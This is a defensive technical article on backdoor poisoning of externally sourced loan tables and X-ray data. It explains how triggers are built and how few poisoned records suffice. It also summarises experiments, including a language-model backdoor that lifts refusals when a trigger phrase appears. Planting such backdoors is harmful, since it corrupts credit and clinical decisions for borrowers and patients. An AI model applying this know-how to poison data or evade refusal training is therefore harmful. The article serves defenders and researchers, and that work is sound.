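# Backdoor poisoning of externally sourced tabular and imaging data in clinical and financial prediction

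## What a backdoor is and why ordinary validation misses it

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a prediction model give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever a particular pattern appears in the input. On every other input, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a small part of the training data. This puts at risk any organisation that trains models on records it did not collect or label itself, such as a lender that buys credit histories or a hospital that pools scans with other hospitals.

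### How a model learns and how its builders test it

A lender might train a model to predict defaults from a table of past loans. Each row describes one loan. The columns hold what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, debts, years in the job), and a final column, the label, records whether the borrower defaulted. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the total loss as low as possible. The loss measures the mismatch between predictions and labels. It is low when the model gives the recorded label a high probability and high when the model favours another. A chest X-ray classifier is trained in the same way, with pixels in place of columns and a radiologist's finding, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", as the label.

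A model can fit its training records well and still fail on new ones, so developers hold back some records as a test set and count how often the model's predictions match the labels. Cross-validation repeats this several times, holding back a different part of the data each time. Both methods assume that the held-back records resemble the inputs the model will receive in use and that their labels are correct. A backdoor can go undetected when either assumption fails.

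### Terms

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it. The trigger might be an odd combination of column values in the loan table or a small mark near the edge of the X-ray. The target class is the output the attacker wants the model to give when the trigger is present. A dishonest borrower wants "will repay". In medicine, either a false alarm or a missed detection can cause harm, and *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks (2021)* covers both.

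A poisoned record is a training row or image that someone has altered or added to teach the model a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that are poisoned. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels of the altered records; in clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned records. However, they suit the common situation in which one party supplies the data and another labels it. A hospital that has its own radiologists relabel every purchased scan corrects false labels but does not remove clean-label poisoning.

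Defenders need some vocabulary of their own.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| External data | Training data that someone other than the organisation training the model collected, labelled or holds |
| Provenance | The documented origin of a dataset and of every change to it since |
| Trusted set | A small dataset whose collection and labels the organisation has verified itself |
| Screening | Searching training records for those likely to be poisoned |
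| Trigger reconstruction | Searching a trained model for a small input change that moves many inputs to one class |
| Seeded test | Planting known triggers in a copy of the data to measure how many of them the checks find |
| Tabular foundation model | A pretrained model that reads labelled example rows at prediction time and predicts a new row from them |
| Context rows | The labelled example rows that a tabular foundation model reads |

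### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also go by the name of poisoning, or look like a backdoor from outside, and they call for different checks.

Availability poisoning degrades the model as a whole, and NIST considers it usually detectable because it causes a large drop in standard performance metrics. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares it with backdoor poisoning under the same protocol, using three simple classifiers and two collections of small greyscale images. On handwritten digits, giving random wrong labels to 20% of the training images reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.1% to 83.0%. A backdoor planted at the same poisoning rate reduced accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, yet the model assigned 98.8% of triggered images from other classes to the target class. Random forests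 lost less than one point of accuracy even with a fifth of the labels wrong, so steady accuracy does not rule out random mislabelling either.

Targeted poisoning aims at one or a few records chosen beforehand, such as a named borrower's application. It needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input when the model is in use. Overall accuracy again gives little warning. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), fine-tuning on the poisoned images reduced the models' accuracy on the full test set only slightly. Published success rates for targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks are not comparable. *SAGE* (2026), a study of data cleaning, uses "attack success rate" for the share of repeated trials in which a single target image receives the attacker's label, whereas for a backdoor the term means the share of many triggered inputs that one model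 misclassifies.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input until a model trained on clean data gets it wrong, so inspecting the training records does not help. A backdoor attacker must alter both the training data, to plant the rule, and a later input, to carry the trigger. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both. A loan applicant already controls part of the input by filling in the form.

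An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) did this by changing the weights of image classifiers after training. Whoever trains or supplies the model can make such changes, and checks on the dataset cannot detect them.

### Why one model can hold both rules

Let the training data contain $n$ records, of which $m$ are poisoned, so that the poisoning rate is $m/n$. Write $F_\theta(x)$ for the prediction that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on input $x$, and $L$ for the loss. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, a study of backdoors in tabular data, express the training problem as a sum of two parts:

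$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n-m}L\big(F_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j),\hat{y}_j\big)\right]$$

The first sum runs over the clean records $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The second runs over the poisoned records $\hat{x}_j$ with the labels $\hat{y}_j$ that the attacker wants the model to learn. The training algorithm receives all $n$ records as one dataset and lowers the total, and only the attacker knows which records are poisoned.

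The two sums mostly do not conflict, so the model can learn the backdoor with few extra mistakes on ordinary cases. Suppose the trigger in the loan table is a pairing of employer code and loan purpose that almost no honest applicant has. The first sum then contains hardly any rows with that pairing, so the model's predictions for them barely affect it. The poisoned rows look like defaulters in every other column but carry the label "repaid". To fit them through income or debt, the model would have to misclassify real defaulters, which would increase the first sum. Making an exception for the odd pairing increases it far less. A decision tree can add a branch for the pairing, and a neural network can devote a few weights to it.

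*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) calls this "learning two classifiers in one" and measures the potential for it with a property called memorization capacity. This is roughly the number of sets of irrelevant, unusual inputs that a family of models can fit with arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. The simplest case in the paper is a linear model with more input dimensions than the honest data use. Putting weight on an unused dimension does not change any prediction on honest data, but a trigger can then change a record's prediction by moving the record along that dimension. Some learning problems have no such spare capacity, and the attack cannot succeed on them.

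They also prove that the number of poisoned records sufficient for the attack does not grow with the amount of clean data, so a tiny percentage can be enough. Five hundred rows are 1% of a table of 50,000 but only 0.01% of a table of five million. The proof assumes that some model in the family labels every ordinary record correctly, which is never true of loan defaults and seldom true of X-ray findings. The result is a reason to consider the number of poisoned records as well as their percentage, but it doesn't establish how many are enough.

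Training also cannot distinguish a planted pattern from a real one. A mark on an X-ray and a genuine sign of disease are both features that predict the label. According to NIST's summary, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) showed that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy (CA) is accuracy on a set $C$ of test records that carry no trigger:

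$$\mathrm{CA}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x)=y\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the attack success rate (ASR), let $t$ be the target class, $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $S$ the set of test records whose true class is not $t$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[F(T(x))=t\big]$$

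Leaving the target class out of $S$ is a convention, and it is worth checking whether a published figure follows it. Khan and Abusaqer do. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also leaves the target class out, because the test should measure the attacker's ability to change a prediction. If 90% of borrowers repay and the target class is "will repay", a harmless model that recognises good borrowers would score close to 90% on a test that included them.

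The second correction is to compare the attack's success rate with that of a clean model, because the trigger alters the input and may push a record towards the target class even when the model contains no backdoor. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers (2024)* reports that a classifier trained on clean data assigned between 41% and 76% of the triggered images to the target class, depending on the network that generated the triggers. After training on data with a 1% poisoning rate, the range was 82% to 97%. Poisoning raised the rate by an average of 34 percentage points, much less than the raw success rates.

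The same mistake is easy to make with tabular data, because most columns carry real information about the outcome. Suppose a trigger raises the stated income and shortens the loan. A clean model might then reclassify 60 of 100 true defaulters as "will repay", because those changes do normally predict repayment, while a poisoned model might reclassify 95. The backdoor accounts for only the additional 35. The comparison with a clean model is just as necessary for the attack by Tajalli and colleagues, who tune their trigger on a clean model before poisoning any data. If the clean model already predicts the target class for most triggered inputs, removing poisoned rows will not fix the problem, because the weakness is in how the model handles altered inputs.

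### Two tests that the backdoor passes

In the first example the lender does everything properly. It tests the loan model on 10,000 applications of its own, with true labels, and none of them contains the trigger. Let $q$ be the share of test records that carry the trigger and $A$ the accuracy on those records. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy}=(1-q)\,\mathrm{CA}+q\,A$$

When $q=0$, the second term is zero, so measured accuracy equals clean accuracy whether the attack success rate is 0% or 100%. If one legitimate application in the 10,000 happens to match the trigger, it can shift measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about 0.36 points for an 85% accuracy on 10,000 records.

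In experiments, backdoor attacks have succeeded with little change in accuracy on clean data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning (2017)*, 57 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of around 90%. The poisoned models scored between 97.5% and 98.0% on the standard test set, compared with 97.83% for the clean model. Truong and colleagues tested different triggers on one architecture and a set of flower photographs. Attack success ranged from 24% to 75%, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 87% and 89%.

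The second example is the more common arrangement. The lender buys one table, shuffles it, and splits it into training and test rows, so the poison lands in both. Assume dirty-label poisoning in 1% of rows, a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of 99%. Of 10,000 test rows, 9,900 are clean and the model gets 8,415 of them right. The other 100 are poisoned. Their recorded label is the attacker's, and the model predicts it for 99 of them, so the test counts 99 successes:

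$$0.99\times 85\%+0.01\times 99\%=85.14\%$$

The backdoor has raised the measured score 0.14 points above clean accuracy, a gain that a validator would either miss or take for a real improvement. Those 99 predictions are all wrong against the true outcomes, so true accuracy on the same 10,000 rows is 84.16%. If the model has learned the backdoor so badly that attack success falls below clean accuracy, the poisoned rows lower the measured score instead, but only slightly because they are so few.

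### What cross-validation, calibration and subgroup tests can show

Cross-validation shows whether performance is stable across parts of the data and whether the model has just memorised its training rows. It can also expose widespread label errors if the builder knows roughly what accuracy to expect. On a poisoned table, it repeats the second example in each fold. Every fold contains its share of poisoned rows and the scores agree, but their agreement gives no information about the trigger. Testing on data from an independent source is better because it removes the false labels from the score, but the lender is then in the same position as in the first example.

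Calibration compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. Among borrowers to whom the model assigns a 20% risk of default, for example, about 20% should default. The comparison averages over the test records, so a backdoor does not affect the calibration curve if none of those records contain the trigger. If the test data includes poisoned records, their false "repaid" labels match the model's confident predictions of repayment, which makes the curve look slightly better than it should.

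Subgroup tests come closest to catching a backdoor, because a trigger defines a subgroup. If every X-ray from one supplier carried the mark, and the hospital had verified the diagnoses itself, testing by supplier would reveal the fall in detected pneumonia. But the builder has to test the right group, and there are a great many. A table with 20 columns, each cut into ten bands, has 1,140 ways to choose three columns and 1,000 combinations of values for each choice, or 1.14 million groups. In a test set of 10,000 rows, the average group has ten rows, so few that thousands of harmless groups will show poor accuracy by chance. An attacker also has good reason to pick a combination that is rare in legitimate records, and the test set may contain no rows from such a group.

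## Finding where outside data enters and who could alter it

Accuracy tests give little warning of a backdoor, so a builder has to start by mapping which people and systems can alter the training data. To make this data map, the builder starts from the file that the training algorithm reads and traces every column, image and label back to the person or device that created it. At each step, the builder records who can add or change records, who can change labels, and which checks the data passes before it moves on. Copying counts as a step because an analyst who exports scans from an archive or joins two tables can alter the result without changing the original.

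The map should also show the path that a new application or scan takes to the finished model. Anyone who appears on both this path and the training data's path deserves the closest attention, because a backdoor attack depends on both.

### A clinical map and a financial map

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from its own archive, partner hospitals and a public dataset. It adds some synthetic images from a generative model because it has too few rare cases. A contractor labels part of the collection, and the hospital retrains the classifier every year. The hospital's map might look like this, although access rights differ between hospitals.

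| Route | Who can write records | Who can change labels | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own image archive and exports | Radiographers, archive administrators, whoever runs the export | Radiologists, and the analyst or software that turns their reports into labels | File format, patient matching, image quality |
| Partner hospitals | Imaging and research staff at every partner | Each partner's radiologists, the coordinating centre | Shared format, totals per site |
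| Public repository | The uploader and the uploader's own sources | The uploader | The host's content rules |
| Labelling contractor | Nobody, if the contractor receives copies and returns only labels | Every annotator and supervisor | Agreement between annotators, a second reading of a sample |
| Synthetic images | Whoever trains the generator or supplies its source images | Whoever sets the class of each generated image | Realism, similarity to real scans, privacy |
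| Yearly retraining | Everyone who can write to the archive | Clinicians who accept or correct the model's findings | Overall accuracy against the previous version |

The row for partner hospitals covers two arrangements. Partners may pool their scans, so the coordinating centre can at least look at them. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own scans and sends only changes to the model's parameters, so the other members never see the scans. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that a dishonest member can then manipulate the parameter changes directly.

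A lender's map has more writers from outside the organisation, since applicants supply part of the data themselves.

| Route | Who can write records | Who can change labels | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own applications and loan book | Applicants, brokers, loan officers | Staff and systems that record repayment | Identity and income checks, reconciliation with payments |
| Credit-bureau feed | Lenders and other firms that report accounts, bureau staff | The reporting firm, if the label comes from the bureau's record of default | Format, matching to the right person, borrowers' disputes |
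| Purchased data | The seller and its suppliers | The seller, if the table includes outcomes | Contract terms, column formats, a trial on past loans |
| Outsourced fraud review | Nobody, if reviewers return only verdicts | Every reviewer | Review of a sample |
| Retraining on recent loans | New applicants and brokers | Repayment systems, debt collectors | Overall accuracy, shifts in column averages |

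The entries for public tables and synthetic rows are the same on the lender's map as on the hospital's. Synthetic data should have its own line on both maps because a generator trained on poisoned records may reproduce the poisoned pattern, and its output then looks like a new dataset with no outside supplier.

Most of the checks in the last column are designed to catch accidents, such as a missing field, a scan filed under the wrong patient or a shift in a supplier's averages. They can miss a poisoned record that is complete, well formatted and plausible. Abtahi and colleagues write that quality monitoring in hospitals is likewise designed to detect mislabelling and technical faults and doesn't account for deliberate manipulation. Public repositories may check even less. A spokesperson for Kaggle, Google's data-sharing site, said that it relies on its community to report where datasets come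 from, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026).

### Who could place the records and present the trigger

Many people with a motive to plant a backdoor could either place enough records with the right labels or present the trigger later, but not both.

A single loan applicant can easily present a trigger, at least in the columns that come from the application form, but would find it much harder to place records in the training data. Each applicant contributes one row, which is added only if the lender approves the loan and then waits to see whether the applicant repays. An applicant would do better to overstate their income, because that doesn't require a backdoor.

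A fraud ring can submit hundreds of applications, but it would still find it hard to poison a model that predicts loan default. The poisoned rows in the earlier loan example looked like defaulters but were labeled "repaid". A lender rejects most applicants who look like defaulters, and a rejected application never gets a repayment label. The ring would also have to repay the loans it got and then wait for the lender to retrain the model.

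Fraud detection is more exposed. If a bank treats every undisputed payment as legitimate, a fraud ring that controls both the sending and receiving accounts can influence the label by not disputing the payment, then make similar payments later. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a survey for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists poisoning fraud-detection models among the capabilities of criminal organisations.

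Insiders have the easiest access to training data. Abtahi and colleagues focus their threat model on radiology technicians, pathology staff, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who can all add or alter records as part of their jobs. They assume these people cannot access the model's code or the training systems. They also warn that developing a model in-house gives no protection, because the same staff supply its data.

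An insider's job determines whether they can present the trigger. A radiographer handles live scans as well as archived ones, while a data analyst may see only exports. At a lender, an employee who can edit training rows needs just one accomplice to apply for a loan. A loan officer could approve the accomplice directly, but the officer's name would be on the decision, whereas a backdoor could keep working after the officer left. Tampering by an employee is the most credible of the lending scenarios because it avoids the fraud ring's difficulty with labels.

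Motives are harder to find in a hospital. Abtahi and colleagues list harm to particular patients, sabotage of an institution, advantage over a rival health system, ideology and personal gain. Most of these motives, other than personal gain, require someone willing to injure patients for an indirect benefit.

An outside attacker can upload a dataset to a public repository or break into a supplier, but cannot be sure who will train on the data. To put a trigger on a particular patient's scan, the attacker would also need access inside the hospital that uses the model, and anyone with that access could change the scan itself without a backdoor. The attack is more plausible in lending, where the attacker can apply for a loan and put the trigger in the application.

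An attacker could avoid having to add a trigger to later inputs by choosing one that occurs naturally. In a hypothetical scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a pneumonia classifier then misses the disease in particular demographic groups. This is unlikely to work if membership in the group is the trigger. Suppose the group accounts for 5% of the images and one in ten of those shows pneumonia. The training data then contains 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images from the group. Another 250 labelled "no pneumonia" would make up less than 5% of the group's pneumonia images, so the model would have a lower loss if it still reported pneumonia. A rare mark on the poisoned images would avoid this conflict, but someone would have to add the mark to later scans.

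In another of their scenarios, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Software that writes up consultations turns the visits into health records, and the hospital later trains on them. The estimated cost is $20,000 to $200,000, or $100 to $400 per recruit, which seems low for attending repeated appointments and keeping the plan secret among hundreds of people. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and note that it has no precedent. They give none of their eight scenarios the high rating, which they reserve for scenarios directly supported by experiments relevant to health care.

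### What has happened in practice

Neither Abtahi and colleagues nor Hershkovitz, in his selection of prominent cases, presents a confirmed backdoor in a deployed clinical or financial model. The eight health-care scenarios from Abtahi and colleagues are threat modelling. Abtahi said in an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that he was not suggesting such attacks were already happening.

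Hershkovitz's four cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, a demonstration on web-scale datasets, a Russian-linked network that placed links in Wikipedia, and an experiment on doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The warfarin experiment comes closest to clinical prediction. Poisoned training records changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. However, the experiment used a research dataset, and the attack disrupted doses generally, not only when a trigger was present.

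The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoored model passes the usual tests and its owner may have no reason to investigate. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, but this is expert judgement, as there are no public cases to measure.

There is better evidence that outsiders can alter data on its way to a model. In the 2023 web-scale demonstration, as Hershkovitz describes it, researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich exploited the time between when a dataset is compiled and when others download it. Some large image collections circulate as lists of web addresses. When a listed domain expires, a new owner can replace the images that later users receive. The researchers calculated that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of a dataset, or 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. They also showed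 that someone could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that false text stayed in the copy after moderators had corrected the live page. A hospital avoids the problem of expired domains if it downloads a fixed set of files and can confirm that nobody has changed them.

In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues intercepted CT scans on a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission, and showed that software could add or remove signs of lung cancer convincingly enough to mislead radiologists. They altered scans used for diagnosis and did not train a backdoored model. The connection between scanner and archive still belongs on the data map, because someone can alter scans there. If a scan is altered on that connection, the archive stores the altered version as the original.

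The third body of evidence involves models that may have reached patients. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, examined two popular Kaggle tables, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They found no information about when, where, why or how the records were collected, and could not verify that either table was authentic. Both tables scored 0 out of 9 on the provenance items of a standard reporting checklist, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where some of the researchers work. Prediction models in 125 published studies had been built on these tables. Three of those models showed evidence of clinical use, and a medical device patent cited one. Another 11 had become computer or phone tools, as reported in The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and two stroke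 calculators were still publicly available.

Simple checks would have raised doubts, because the tables contained thousands of duplicate patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real clinical data. Several papers gave conflicting origins for the stroke table. Some named clinics in Bangladesh, and another named "prestigious healthcare organizations". When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. The models also appeared in 86 review articles, which gave them further credibility without anyone going back to check the source.

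Removing the data has proved difficult. Kaggle's spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the two tables broke no rules and that such datasets were for benchmarking and development, not medical decisions. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Kaggle took down a separate collection of supposed stroke photographs, which included celebrities and people with a different condition, but only after a dental journal complained about copyright. The stroke table stayed online after that removal.

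These datasets show that an anonymous uploader's records can pass through authors, reviewers and developers and influence a tool for patients. An attacker could place records by the same route, but would still need a way to present the trigger. Nobody has shown that any of these datasets contains a backdoor.

### A fixed number of records or a fixed share

Clean records in a large dataset dilute poisoned ones, but this only helps if the attack needs a fixed share of the rows rather than a fixed number. Suppose 250 poisoned rows are enough in a table of 50,000, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In a table of five million, an attacker who needs the same share must place 25,000 rows, while one who needs the same number still needs only 250. In the second case, a contributor too small to notice becomes a serious risk.

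The strongest evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, then measured whether the phrase made each model produce gibberish. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

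Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution. Another experiment fixed the model size at 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

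In the experiment closest to an ordinary prediction task, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. But the added examples were all harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests that the model should refuse always matched the number of poisoned ones. The comparison with loan data is therefore imperfect, because a lender whose table grows a hundredfold also acquires about a hundred times as many genuine defaulters.

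For tables, the answer can depend on a detail of the training method. Many models minimise the loss plus a penalty on large weights, which discourages them from relying on rare patterns. Suppose a logistic regression needs a weight $w$ on some column to learn the backdoor, and only poisoned rows use that column. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting fall in average loss on the $m$ poisoned rows, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. If the method averages the loss over all $n$ rows, the backdoor lowers the total only when

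$$\frac{m}{n}\,\Delta>\lambda w^{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>\frac{\lambda w^{2}}{\Delta}\,n$$

If $\lambda$ is constant and the method averages the losses, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the table's rows. If the method adds up the losses instead, the condition becomes $m\Delta>\lambda w^{2}$, which does not depend on the size of the table, so the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned rows. Both versions are common. Manoj and Blum's proof that a fixed number can be enough does not include the $\lambda$ penalty.

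For images, whether adding clean data reduces the model's exposure to the trigger depends on how the length of training is set. If a hospital always trains for five passes through its data, 250 poisoned images give the model 1,250 exposures, whatever the size of the dataset. If it always trains on a million image presentations, increasing the dataset from 100,000 images to a million cuts the exposures from 2,500 to 250, because each poisoned image appears once instead of ten times.

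The claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a health-care model comes from Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and ran no attacks themselves. The range combines different kinds of model, trigger and task, with success rates typically of 60% or more. Much of the image evidence comes from standard collections of everyday photographs, and only some from medical images. Abtahi and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues for their general statement that the number of samples needed does not depend on dataset size, so the statement repeats the language-model result and does not independently confirm it.

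Their evidence on images is limited. They state that an image classifier needs roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million, but they cite only one 2019 paper for this and do not describe the experiment. For vision transformers, their table of results cites a 2018 paper, published two years before that type of image model was introduced, though a note to the table refers to further studies in a supplement. In the 2017 experiment described earlier, 57 poisoned samples were enough, but a result at one dataset size cannot show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data.

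The language-model result therefore does not automatically apply to loan tables or X-rays. A builder who has not tested this on their own model should still assume that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned records, because assuming it takes a fixed share of the dataset would mean ignoring small contributors who might be able to plant one. That means adding a record count to every row of the data map and marking anyone who could write a few hundred records.

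The count should be kept separately for each contributor. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals that each supply 20,000 records, where 250 of one hospital's records are poisoned. The poisoning rate is 0.025% across the million pooled records but 1.25% within that hospital's contribution, so the poison is fifty times as concentrated when a reviewer examines that hospital's records separately.

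## Judging how exposed a tabular model is

In published experiments on tables, a few hundred rows were often enough to plant a backdoor in the model, and in one case 37 were enough. A contributor who can write that many rows can therefore be a threat. How far these results apply to a particular lender or hospital depends on the columns in its table, who can fill them in, and the type of model.

### How tables differ from images

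Researchers first developed backdoor attacks for image classifiers. Every pixel in an image uses the same scale, and neighbouring pixels are related, so a trigger can be a small mark in a corner. Table columns have no meaningful order, so a trigger in a table is a list of columns and the values to put in them.

Each column also has its own range and distribution. Adding 10 to a pixel's brightness is always a slight change. Adding 10 to a borrower's monthly income is trivial, adding it to their age is noticeable, and adding it to their number of missed payments would get the application rejected. Categorical columns are even more restrictive. Software often splits a loan's purpose into yes/no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes", so a row with two purposes would stand out at once.

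There is no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a row is. For an image, researchers can add up the differences between pixels. The obvious equivalent for a table divides the change in each column $j$ by that column's standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and combines the results:

$$d(x,\hat{x})=\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\hat{x}_j-x_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^{2}}$$

A distance measure fails for categories, because there is no meaningful distance between "car" and "wedding". It also ignores relationships between columns. An age of 19 and 15 years in the same job are each ordinary, but no applicant has both. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a good measure would score both the similarity of each column and the relationships between columns, which a specialist in the field may need to specify. Until someone builds such a measure, calling a tabular trigger stealthy can only mean that it got past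 the checks tried in that paper.

### Three kinds of trigger

The invented loan application below shows the three kinds of trigger that researchers have tested. Changes from the honest version are in bold.

| Column | Honest application | Impossible value | Rare combination | Pattern of missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Years at address | 6 | **140** | 6 | **blank** |
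| Housing | Rents | Rents | Rents | Rents |
| Loan purpose | Car | Car | **Home improvement** | Car |
| Work phone | Given | Given | Given | **blank** |
| Second phone (optional) | blank | blank | blank | **Given** |

An impossible value is the easiest trigger for a model to learn, because no clean row contains it. A decision tree needs only one split, for example at 100 years, to separate the poisoned rows from all the others. Such a value is also the easiest trigger to stop, since a range check on the form would reject it. Placeholder codes can weaken that check, because if the lender's system writes 999 for "unknown", the column already holds values that make no sense as years.

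A trigger made from a rare combination of common values passes every range check. For example, many loan applicants rent and many borrow for home improvement, but few do both. The model has to learn to react to the pair but not to either value alone, because many clean rows contain one of them. This makes the backdoor harder to plant and usually requires more poisoned rows.

A pattern of missing values can act as a trigger without any false entries. An applicant can leave some boxes blank and fill in others. Gaps are normal in hospital records because staff treating an emergency can't record everything. A hypothetical patient's record might show a coma score every hour but no blood glucose between the second hour and the ninth. The pattern can work as a trigger only if the model receives information about the gaps. Some models use this information by default, including XGBoost, a widely used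 method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. At each split, it learns which way to send rows with a missing value.

### Fixed triggers in loan data and other large tables

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested impossible values and rare combinations. Their simulated attacker could see the training data but knew nothing about the model. The LOAN table held 589,000 loans with 68 columns. The others described forest cover (581,000 rows, seven classes), simulated particle collisions (HIGGS, 11 million rows) and astronomical objects (100,000 rows, three classes). They also made a synthetic table to study the effect of column importance.

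They attacked TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to weigh parts of the input against each other, and then repeated the attacks on XGBoost and on DeepFM, a neural network of a different design.

When the trigger was an impossible value in a single column, poisoning 3% of the training rows produced attack success rates of about 100% on the three attention networks in all but one case, even with the least effective column. Far fewer rows were often enough. TabNet, for example, learned the backdoor in the forest-cover table from 37 poisoned rows, or 0.01% of the training data.

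The rare combination consisted of three values that were each common but never appeared together in a clean row. It needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%, at which the attack success rate was again close to 100% for most pairs of model and table. Attack success averaged 90% for SAINT on the astronomical data. For DeepFM on the loan data, it ranged from 81% to 99% over five runs at the same poisoning rate, so a single training run can misrepresent how exposed a model is.

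Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments. On the loan table it was only 66% to 67% to begin with, yet the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen prediction almost every time. A hard prediction problem therefore gives no protection.

Most of the measured success on HIGGS does not come from poisoning, because the rare combination used there led even a clean model to predict the target class for most rows.

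The clean-label variant put an impossible value into rows that already belonged to the target class and did not change their labels. The attack's success rate exceeded 90% in most experiments. It did not reach a high level with SAINT on the two tables with more than two classes, and it rose slowly to 83% with XGBoost on forest cover.

On the forest cover data, the clean-label attack on TabNet needed about three times as many poisoned rows as the dirty-label attack (121 against 37). The reported rates differ far more, by a factor of about 200 (nearly 2% against 0.01%), because Pleiter and colleagues count the clean-label rate as a share of the target class, which had only 6,075 training rows.

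With clean-label poisoning, a fraud ring could poison a lender's training data by taking out loans, repaying them and putting the trigger in every application. It would not need rows that look like defaulters but carry the label "repaid". It would still have to fund perhaps a hundred or more genuine loans and wait for the lender to retrain. The lender's form would also have to accept the trigger. Pleiter and colleagues tested clean-label poisoning only with an impossible value as the trigger, which a range check would reject.

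The experiments give little reason to think a lender can protect itself by guarding only its most important columns. When very few rows were poisoned, the choice of trigger column could change the required poisoning rate by a factor of twenty or more, but no rule predicted the best column on every table. Important columns made better triggers on HIGGS and the synthetic table, but on the loan table, less important columns often worked better with SAINT and FT-Transformer. Columns with tightly clustered values tended to be more effective than columns with evenly spread values.

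### A trigger that changes from row to row

The triggers in those experiments put the same values into every poisoned row. In the CatBack attack, Tajalli and colleagues instead apply the same shift to every row. The shift can affect any column, including categorical ones, and they keep each result within the column's valid range. Two triggered rows can therefore end up with different values, so a reviewer may have no single odd combination to search for.

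They tested it on five public tables with TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer and XGBoost. The table below gives the range of attack success rates across models and target classes. The last column shows how the rare-combination trigger from Pleiter and colleagues performed in the same tests.

| Dataset | Rows | CatBack, 1% poisoned | Google AutoML, 2% poisoned | Attacker sees 10% of the data, 2% poisoned | Rare combination, 2% poisoned |
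|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 11,162 | 85–99% | 97% | 52–83% | 24–99% |
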